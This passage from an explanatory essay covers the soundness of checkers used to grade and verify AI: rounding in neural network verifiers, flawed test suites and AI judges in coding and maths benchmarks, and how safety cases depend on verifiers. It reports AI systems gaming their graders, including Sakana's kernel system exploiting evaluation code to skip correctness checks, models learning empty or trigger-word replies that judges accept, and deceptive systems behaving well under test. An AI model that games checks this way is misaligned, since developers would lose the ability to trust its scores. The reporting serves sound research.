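Outward rounding is more practical if the bounds also allow for the network's own rounding errors. ERAN, an older verifier, has a mode that does this for 32-bit networks. Murray's new method keeps the Lipschitz check but subtracts an extra amount from m, large enough to cover the worst rounding error at x and at every input within ε. It can also run the network in double precision and measure how much the 32-bit values differ, which often allows a smaller subtraction. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method certified and the network classified correctly.

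| Test images | Lipschitz check, no rounding | Murray's method | With measurements | ERAN, no rounding | ERAN, 32-bit mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 0.00 |
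| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.00 |

ERAN measures distance differently and had to cover a smaller set of changes, so it is fairest to compare each tool's results with and without rounding. ERAN's 32-bit mode is almost useless on four of the five networks. Murray's method loses little except on the photographs, where the basic check certifies about half as many correctly classified images as it does without rounding.

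Murray's method also rejected every false verdict from the earlier experiments. But it certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual distances, so it rejected thousands of images for which nobody has found a violation. With 16-bit arithmetic, which some specialised AI chips use because it is faster, it certified nothing on any network.

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier that produced these figures is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines with no such proof. The theory assumes that the computer rounds each operation separately in the standard way, so Murray ran the networks in a simple program that does this. The theory doesn't yet cover the many real systems that combine several operations into one or use specialised hardware routines. Jia and Rinard urge the developers of sound verifiers to state which ways of running a network their results apply to.

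Another option is to change the network to a quantised one, which uses only a limited set of values, often whole numbers, so its sums can be exact and their order no longer matters. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, translates such a network into an optimisation problem that matches its behaviour bit for bit. But solvers for these problems usually calculate in floating point, so the verifier can still make rounding errors. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers knew much less about training robust quantised networks than robust ordinary ones.

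The most direct approach is to verify the program that will run. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 test problems in C with known correct answers, ranging from single functions such as SoftSign to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They tested eight general-purpose software verifiers, which model floating-point arithmetic and so should not need the real-number assumption. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest, so about one in five of their answers was wrong.

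## Test suites and AI judges as graders of AI work

Developers of neural network verifiers aim for soundness, but hardly anyone claims it for the checkers that grade most of language models' work. A test suite runs a program on a fixed set of inputs and accepts it if the outputs are right. An AI judge is a language model that reads an answer and accepts or rejects it. AI developers still treat these verdicts as the truth when they score and train models.

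*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of how checker errors affect a training method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. A common version subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the checker accepts 2 of 8 answers, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer scores about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. The scores depend only on which answers the checker accepted, whether or not those answers were right.

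### More tests, lower scores

HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, became a standard measure of coding ability. One task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Its original tests used only whole numbers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a model-written program that passed these tests even though it cut every number down to a whole number, turning 2.7 into 2.

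Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, looked systematically for incorrect code that passes the tests in the HumanEval benchmark. They used language models and automatic changes to existing inputs to produce about 80 times as many tests as the original. The larger suite, HumanEval+, lowered models' scores by up to 28.9%. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong.

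Longer test suites can also be faulty. When Stroebl and colleagues used the extended version of a similar benchmark, MBPP, they dropped 28 tasks because the new tests rejected every program, from any model, that had passed the old ones. The main cause was a comparison function that raised an error on very large numbers.

SWE-bench uses larger tasks, each of which asks a model to write a patch for a reported problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A patch is accepted if it passes the tests that came with the project's own fix. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write extra tests and ran them on both the human fix and the accepted patches. If the two behaved differently, two people with software testing experience investigated why. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in x and y, but the original test covered only the case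 where both had gaps. One AI system's patch passed that test but stopped with an error when only x had a gap.

In SWE-bench Verified, at least 26 of the 500 tasks had inadequate tests, even though human reviewers had already screened them. For those 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong. The program that read the test logs was also faulty. It was written to read each result from a single line, so when a result ran over two lines it could mistake a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test. IronFleet's build tool similarly misread the output of the program that did the checking.

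Yu and colleagues found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had counted as passes, in Verified and a smaller set, Lite. Correcting them changed 11 rankings on one leaderboard and 18 on the other. The true number of wrong patches could be higher, because a wrong patch still passes if it happens to agree with the human fix on the extra tests.

### OpenAI's audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. Its report *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised.

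The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the implementation that the task did not mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that gave the function another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three.
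- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, so the figure is not an error rate for all 500. Such tasks are more likely to reveal tests that reject correct work than tests that accept bad work, since models usually pass the latter. Yu and colleagues started from patches that had passed, so they mostly found tests that accept bad work.

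Models had also seen the solutions in training, a problem that even perfect tests would not have fixed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the Django project had added this parameter around version 4.1. Its patch passed the tests, but this was evidence of memory more than of programming skill.

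OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The humans and the agents differed most over tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which the humans chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

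By then the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be correct work that happened to fit an over-strict test, but we can't tell how many from the score alone.

### Sakana's fast kernels

Most wrong passes in those benchmarks were probably accidents. A case from February 2025 shows what can happen when a program searches for whatever scores best. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, had built a system that uses language models to write CUDA kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on Nvidia's graphics chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented it as the first comprehensive system for discovering and optimising kernels automatically. The company claimed that the kernels could run 10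 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer" generated many kernels and refined the best through a process modelled on evolution. Evaluation code was supposed to reject any kernel that gave wrong results. A reader who posts as main_horse tested some of the published kernels and found that the system had cheated. The newsletter Import AI (2025) said the system had in effect graded its own work. In a statement quoted in an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana admitted that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

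A kernel that skips its work runs very fast, so a search for speed will favour it once it passes the check. The largest reported speedups therefore most needed rechecking. The rest of the statement, reposted in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, said that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, made the evaluation code more robust and promised to revise the paper and its results. An outsider could expose the error because the company had published the kernels, so anyone with a suitable chip could time them and compare their output.

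Gabor and Lynch (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave AI programming tools chances to game their tests, then compared ways to catch them. According to human reviewers, an AI judge that read the resulting code was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and extra hidden tests added little. This is evidence in favour of AI judges, but it covers unambiguous cheating and not subtle mistakes.

### Grading answers by rule and by model

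Answers to mathematics problems seem easier to grade than programs. A program applies hand-written rules to decide whether the model's answer is equivalent to the developer's reference answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers of this kind. They used GPT-4o to label the answers as right or wrong, after confirming on 1,000 examples that its labels agreed closely with human ones.

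More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were right, but the rules rejected 14% of the right answers on average, and 22% on a harder set of problems. They could fail to recognise, for example, that 180 minutes is 3 hours or that an angle of 0.5π is 90°.

The 99% is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which doesn't mean that the checker accepts less than 1% of wrong answers. Suppose that 80% of the answers are right and the checker accepts 86% of those. If 99% of the answers it accepts are right, it has accepted about 3.5% of the wrong ones. Rules can also fail on particular kinds of answers in ways that don't show up in an average. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that found one checker accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

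Huang and colleagues used a small language model as a second judge, which rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected in order to recover correct ones. Training with this combination raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 57.3, from 55.0 with rules alone. They then trained the judge further to make it more accurate. On a fixed sample, the share of its accepted answers that were correct rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers that it accepted rose from 49% to 62%.

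Training went worse with the better judge. After about 450 steps, the rewards jumped, but GPT-4o's grades for the model's answers then fell steeply. The model had learned to reply with a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text, and the judge accepted both. The model's best average score was 55.6, barely above the result with rules alone.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the same weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's answers had shrunk to a few words that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept approving them even though it had the reference answer. The researchers then tried ten empty or formulaic replies on a range of judges. Gupta and Joshi report average acceptance rates of 6.0% for OpenAI's o1, 14.6% for GPT-4o, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 80.6% for Llama-3-70B. All these models are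 now old, and the rates vary so much between them that they are a poor guide to any current judge.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by training new judges on 20,000 examples of openings with no content, all labelled as wrong. These judges accepted almost none of the ten replies in most tests, though the larger one still accepted up to about 5% on one set of questions. Huang and colleagues had some success with a judge that gives its verdict directly instead of writing out its reasoning first. In a training run with this judge, rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's grades throughout.

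### Why a judge has an accuracy but no proof

A proof of soundness needs an exact statement of what counts as correct and an argument that covers every possible input. The sorting checker has both. For most questions in ordinary language, nobody can write the exact statement, and the argument would have to cover everything a network with billions of parameters might do with any text. Neural network verifiers prove much less than this, and they struggle even with networks thousands of times smaller.

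Developers measure how often an AI judge agrees with people on a sample of answers. This is useful evidence about similar answers, but the sample usually comes from models that were not trained to score well with that judge, so it may contain none of the kinds of wrong answers that such training will produce. Huang and colleagues' improved judge was more accurate on the sample, but the model then began to write answers of a kind that the sample hardly contained.

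Accuracy can change even when no model is exploiting the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were more convincing. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because their errors overlap. In another study they cite, nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes.

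### Many attempts at one checker

Suppose that a checker accepts 0.1% of bad attempts and that its errors are independent. The chance that at least one of n bad attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

If a verifier wrongly accepts one in a thousand incorrect answers, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 63% after a thousand incorrect attempts and 95% after three thousand. An error rate that seems negligible for one answer is therefore high for a model that can easily produce thousands.

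Real attempts are not independent, so the 63% figure is too high for a model that keeps making the same mistake. A test suite gives the same verdict each time it runs the same deterministic program, and a rejected program will still fail if the model submits it a thousand times.

A more important problem with the formula is that it ignores the model's ability to learn from success. A checker that accepts 0.1% of bad attempts would accept about 100 out of 100,000 independent ones. But suppose the first acceptance, after about a thousand attempts, reveals a flaw that works every time. The model can then reuse it to pass all the remaining 99,000. RLVR has this effect because it makes whatever the checker accepted more likely next time. The 0.1% rate may have been accurate, but only for attempts made before the model found the flaw.

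Feedback also helps a deliberate attacker. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an attacker tried to find patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests, using a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The attacker succeeded on 18.4% of the tasks with a single try and on 28.5% with repeated tries.

Stroebl and colleagues studied what happens when a model keeps writing new programs until one passes the tests. Many researchers hoped that this would let cheap, weak models match expensive ones. But for any one task, making more attempts does not make a passing program more likely to be correct. If a strong model's first attempts are correct more often than a weak model's passing programs, the weak model cannot match it, however many attempts it makes. On HumanEval, with the original tests as the checker and the extended tests as the standard for correctness, several models' passing programs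 were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

Across a mix of tasks, later attempts are correct less often, because the easy tasks are soon finished and the hard ones remain. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to the results of Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply the following results, as percentages of all tasks.

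| Attempt | First pass, program correct | First pass, program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| All attempts, without limit | 71.6 | 28.4 |

By the third attempt, a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts, even if computing costs nothing. If the harm is ten times the good, the user shouldn't try at all. In the experiments, when the harm was set at four times the good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown.

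Resampling is still useful when wrong answers do little harm, since it raises the share of tasks with a correct program from 56% to 72% in this example. The best number of attempts was much larger for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not identify why. They made an exception for proof checkers, which they called "oracle" verifiers, meaning that whatever they accept is guaranteed to be correct. This was a common view before AI models began finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026.

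### How much error training can tolerate

Training averages over many acceptances, whereas someone who resamples relies on just one, and this is the basis of the best reply to worries about faulty graders. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse training with one number, J, the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.5. Many wrong answers earn a reward, but right answers earn more on average, so training should gradually favour them.

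In their model, the probability p that the language model gives a wrong answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²,

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model gives some right answers and some wrong ones. If J is positive, p therefore falls towards 0. If J is 0, nothing systematic happens, and if J is negative, training makes the model worse. Errors slow learning down without changing where it ends.

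The tests in the resampling example have J = 0.75. According to this model, training with them could eventually remove all the wrong answers, whereas resampling cannot exceed 72%. This difference depends on the tests' errors being random, so that no kind of wrong answer does better than the right one.

Experiments on Python tasks showed the predicted change of direction at J = 0. But real training stops at some point, so slower learning leads to a lower score. Gupta and Joshi report that the trained model scored about 15 or 16 with J = 0.3, compared with 20.8 when the checker made no errors. The lower of the two scores at J = 0.3 came from a checker whose errors were mostly false acceptances.

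Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report more encouraging results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained the model Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks and gave each group of answers a fixed probability of having all its verdicts reversed. The average score was within 1 percentage point of the score with correct verdicts when that probability was 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, although the margins of error allow somewhat larger losses. At 40%, the score fell sharply.

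Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every score in it. If a share q of groups is reversed, the training signal keeps its direction on average but is multiplied by 1 − 2q, which is 0.4 when q is 30%. Reversing the verdicts on individual answers did more damage, and a rate of only 10% lowered performance by 3 to 5 points. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a task came up again, which they say does not represent a checker with lasting blind spots. When they used real AI judges, the best score was 0.871 with a large judge and 0.704 with a small one, compared with 0.900 with the true test results.

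Wrong reference answers are a more lasting kind of error. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, performance changed little when up to 30% of the references were wrong. Qwen models still performed well in mathematics and science with as many as 70% wrong, but performance fell at 50% wrong for Llama, and for Qwen on graph problems.

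In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked a set of supposedly wrong reference answers and found that 16.4% were right, so experiments with such data contain less error than they appear to. With references they had confirmed to be wrong, accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors grew, and five improved training algorithms did no better than the basic one. One of the five, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses a small language model to review some of the answers that the grading rules rejected. It estimates how often the rules reject right answers and adjusts training to compensate. This helped when the rules were too strict, but it cannot correct a wrong reference.

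The choice of model is another reason to discount the most impressive results. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. One Qwen model improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark when its rewards were completely random. Researchers disagree about why, but when given the first 60% of each problem in that benchmark, the model could complete more than half of them from memory. Such a model may seem to tolerate a bad checker when it is learning little from the checker. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed, even though J was 0.4.

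The reply is weakest where a model can learn to trigger the checker's errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a perfect checker to which they added one fault at a time. Random errors and systematic false rejections mostly just delayed learning. Systematic false acceptances could do lasting harm. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with the perfect checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write something that looked like a Python program and to invent its output.

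The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, and collapse could follow even when false acceptances were very rare at first. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, caused only a plateau.

A flaw can have this effect only if the model is able to exploit it. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, incomplete tests for Python tasks raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on new tasks, and the model did not exploit the gaps more as training went on. Huang and colleagues suspect that one of their weaker judges held up during training only because the model was not capable enough to find the judge's flaws. If so, a checker that has been safe for training one model may not be safe for training a more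 capable one.

Using a better checker on some steps helps, but preventing some failures requires using it often. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to make progress delayed where it had otherwise plateaued. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the word that triggered the false acceptances.

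## Safety arguments that depend on a checker

Training averages over many verdicts, so some of a grader's errors cancel out. But a decision to start a dangerous machine may depend on a single verdict. If the safety argument relies on the verifier having accepted the design, and the verifier was wrong, the machine can be unsafe even if every other step of the argument is correct.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters when the claimed risk is very small. Their main example was particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

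P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|¬A)·P(¬A).

Here P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|¬A) is the probability if it is flawed. A safety report gives only P(X|A), because no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is flawed.

Suppose a report gives the risk of disaster as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The reader should therefore put the risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If more precise work within the same argument lowered that figure to one in a trillion, the total would fall by only about 0.1%.

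A report may also claim that a disaster is impossible, for example by citing a formal proof that a machine can never enter a dangerous state. P(X|A) is then zero, so the first term disappears, but the second remains. A now covers the whole trusted base, including the checker and the specification.

### How often safety arguments fail

Ord and his co-authors looked for evidence about P(¬A) in the records of other fields. They cite an estimate that 0.1–1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time when they give drugs, even though they know that lives depend on it. Ord and his co-authors conclude from such figures that it is not unreasonable to assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

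They also examined a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State, which used about 30 steps to show that the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the claimed risk.

The argument did have a gap. It relied on the Moon and stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so their survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year.

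The argument was flawed, but its conclusion was apparently still right. This makes the formula hard to apply, because both probabilities depend on which mistakes make A false. If any mistake does, P(¬A) is high, but P(X|¬A) should be low because most mistakes are harmless. If only serious mistakes do, P(¬A) is lower and P(X|¬A) is higher. Someone who estimates P(¬A) from retraction rates and P(X|¬A) by guessing about serious mistakes will overstate the risk.

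### Objections to the numbers

A more basic objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. Ord and his co-authors admit that people have very little idea what value to give P(X|¬A). *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, answers a similar objection by noting that the shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials either. Because doing nothing is also a choice, risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert estimates.

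That justifies using rough numbers but doesn't make them more accurate. It is safer to use the formula to work out how small the unknown numbers must be for the risk to be acceptable. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, Ord and his co-authors suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, P(X|¬A)·P(¬A) must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one in 10,000 such arguments is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. A defender of the collider can then try to argue for that figure directly.

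When a report claims a risk of one in a billion, extra uncertainty will probably raise the estimate, because almost any plausible value of P(X|¬A) is higher than that, whereas it could as easily lower an estimate of 50% as raise it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking about black holes at the LHC, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A mistake in the physics is so much more likely than this that a judge can learn almost nothing about the actual risk from the figure.

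Ord and his co-authors argue that the formula doesn't rule out acts like dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't end the world, but without any plausible mechanism, keeping hold of it is just as likely to do so. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the one-in-a-billion figure at face value, the estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

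Adding another argument that doesn't fail for the same reasons reduces the second term. The LHC's physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate. If that was wrong, they argued, stable black holes would keep their electric charge, so the Earth would already have trapped those made by cosmic rays. If that was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars showed that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly did not exist. Each later argument guards against the failure of the earlier ones, much as a second proof checker guards against bugs in the first.

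### Tool qualification in aviation

Aviation engineers face the same problem with the tools they use to write and check flight software. Their rules depend mainly on whether anybody checks what a tool produces, and they don't require a value for P(¬A).

DO-178C is the main guidance on software for aircraft, and DO-330 is its companion on software tools. In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration tells applicants to satisfy the relevant objectives of both. A tool needs "qualification" if it replaces, reduces or automates a step that the guidance requires, and nobody verifies its output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that projects don't normally qualify their compiler, because they test the compiled program. But if a tool turns diagrams into source code for the most critical software, and nobody compares the code with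 the diagrams, it needs the highest qualification level, which has 76 objectives.

Most tools that only check software need the lowest qualification level, which has 14 objectives. The tool's developer does not have to provide any documents about how it was built. Applicants treat the tool as a black box and show that it does what they need. The requirements are lenient because a checking tool can miss an error but cannot introduce one into the aircraft.

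Relying on a checking tool that has not been proven reliable makes sense when the tool is one of many safeguards and the programmers are trying to write correct code. An error then causes harm only if it gets into the code and every safeguard misses it. Relying on the tool makes less sense when it is the only safeguard or when the code comes from something that has learned to pass the check.

Qualifying a tool also raises the question of whether the tools used to check it need qualification. According to another paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, tools used to build or verify a tool may need qualification themselves, but only for the four higher levels. An ordinary checking tool is treated as a black box, and the tools behind it need no qualification. This cutoff is arbitrary in the way Alston complained about, but it keeps the process short enough to finish an aeroplane.

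Certificates let engineers avoid qualifying a complicated verifier. *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues) describes two case studies with Kind 2, a program that checks models of control software against stated properties. In the first, the team prepared the evidence needed to qualify Kind 2 itself. In the second, Kind 2 produced a proof certificate with its answer, and a separate, qualified proof checker examined the certificate, so Kind 2 did not need to be qualified. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017), a report for NASA, examines whether applicants could qualify such a proof checker under DO-330. Certificates are used the same way with SAT solvers, but here a regulator's rule gives engineers a reason to adopt them.

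### A component that may be perfect

Nuclear engineers ask for probabilities but have difficulty combining them. The Sizewell B power station in England has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The main system's developers had to show that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is much simpler, uses no software, and might have no design faults.

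Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to use that difference. Call the complicated system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If B is perfect, the reactor always shuts down. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. The reactor then fails to shut down only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

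P(both systems fail on a random demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the events are independent. Failures of two ordinary programs usually aren't, as Knight and Leveson found, because a demand that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. But whether B is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so once p_A is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the current demand.

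In practice, assessors have to estimate both numbers, and their estimates may be linked. If A fails a test, for instance, they may suspect that the designers of both systems misunderstood what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that some fault affects both systems, and assume that such a fault always causes a failure. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

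where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², it comes to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Half of that is C. If a better proof reduced P_B to one in 10,000, the bound would fall only to about one in 99,000. The value of C comes from a British rule for nuclear plants, under which assessors do not accept claims below one in 100,000 for faults that several systems share.

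Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, later returned to the problem that an assessor's beliefs about p_A and p_B are not independent. One method that avoids assuming independence is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that p_B is too, the doubts add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

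A component that has been proved correct may still not be "perfect" in this sense, because its specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby also allow for doubts about the proof tools, and consider values of P_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a thoroughly analysed component. They want similar caution about P_A, because random testing supports an estimate of P_A only if the test inputs match real use and the method for judging the results is sound.

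Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the danger of bad requirements with an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but not in the tanks that fed those engines. Of the two computers that controlled the fuel pumps, the one the system rated healthier could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer was designed to ignore its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring what the aircraft needs to fly safely, such as fuel in the right tanks, instead of whether each component meets its own requirements.

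The same bound applies to two proof checkers if a proof has to pass both. Suppose an ordinary checker accepts one in 1,000 bad proofs, and there is a 1% chance that a verified checker is unsound. The chance that both accept a random bad proof is then at most one in 100,000. But the bound assumes a random demand, and Kumar did not choose the Collatz proof at random. If someone can find a bad proof that the ordinary checker accepts, p_A is effectively 1, and the bound rises to 1%.

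### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want AI developers to give the kind of assurance that nuclear regulators demand. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot provide it, because testers may miss a dangerous input that an adversary later finds, and a deceptive system might behave well only when it detects a test. The 17 co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They propose three components:

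- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. The specification would require the system to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen. The verifier would establish that the risk from each accepted sequence was below a fixed bound. The AI could remain a black box, because nothing it produced would take effect without passing the verifier.

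Dalrymple and his co-authors rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1 and a standard set of tests is level 2, so the test suites that grade most AI-written code would be near the bottom. Level 6 is a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever. At level 8, the user also knows how much remains uncovered when the search stops. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that the probability is zero, and level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof. Dalrymple and his co-authors say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, though their definition of a guaranteed safe system also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit.

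Dalrymple and colleagues say little about whether the verifier itself can be trusted. They explain in a footnote that finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. People would therefore need to understand only those lines, not the AI or its proof. They are right that such small checkers exist, and HOL Light's kernel is one. But Lean's kernel was also supposed to be small enough to trust. The footnote also covers only the last step, since a checker of any size will accept a valid proof based on an inaccurate model of the world.

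Another footnote addresses that problem. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step a second, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 92% after a day, but only 7.5% after 30 days. This is a worst case, because it counts every error in the model as a disaster, but it shows how quickly a proof's guarantee can weaken as the system keeps running.

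The proposal therefore includes separate monitoring software that compares the world model's predictions with what happens while the AI runs. If the two differ, a simpler backup system takes over and brings the machine to a safe state.

### The dispute over world models

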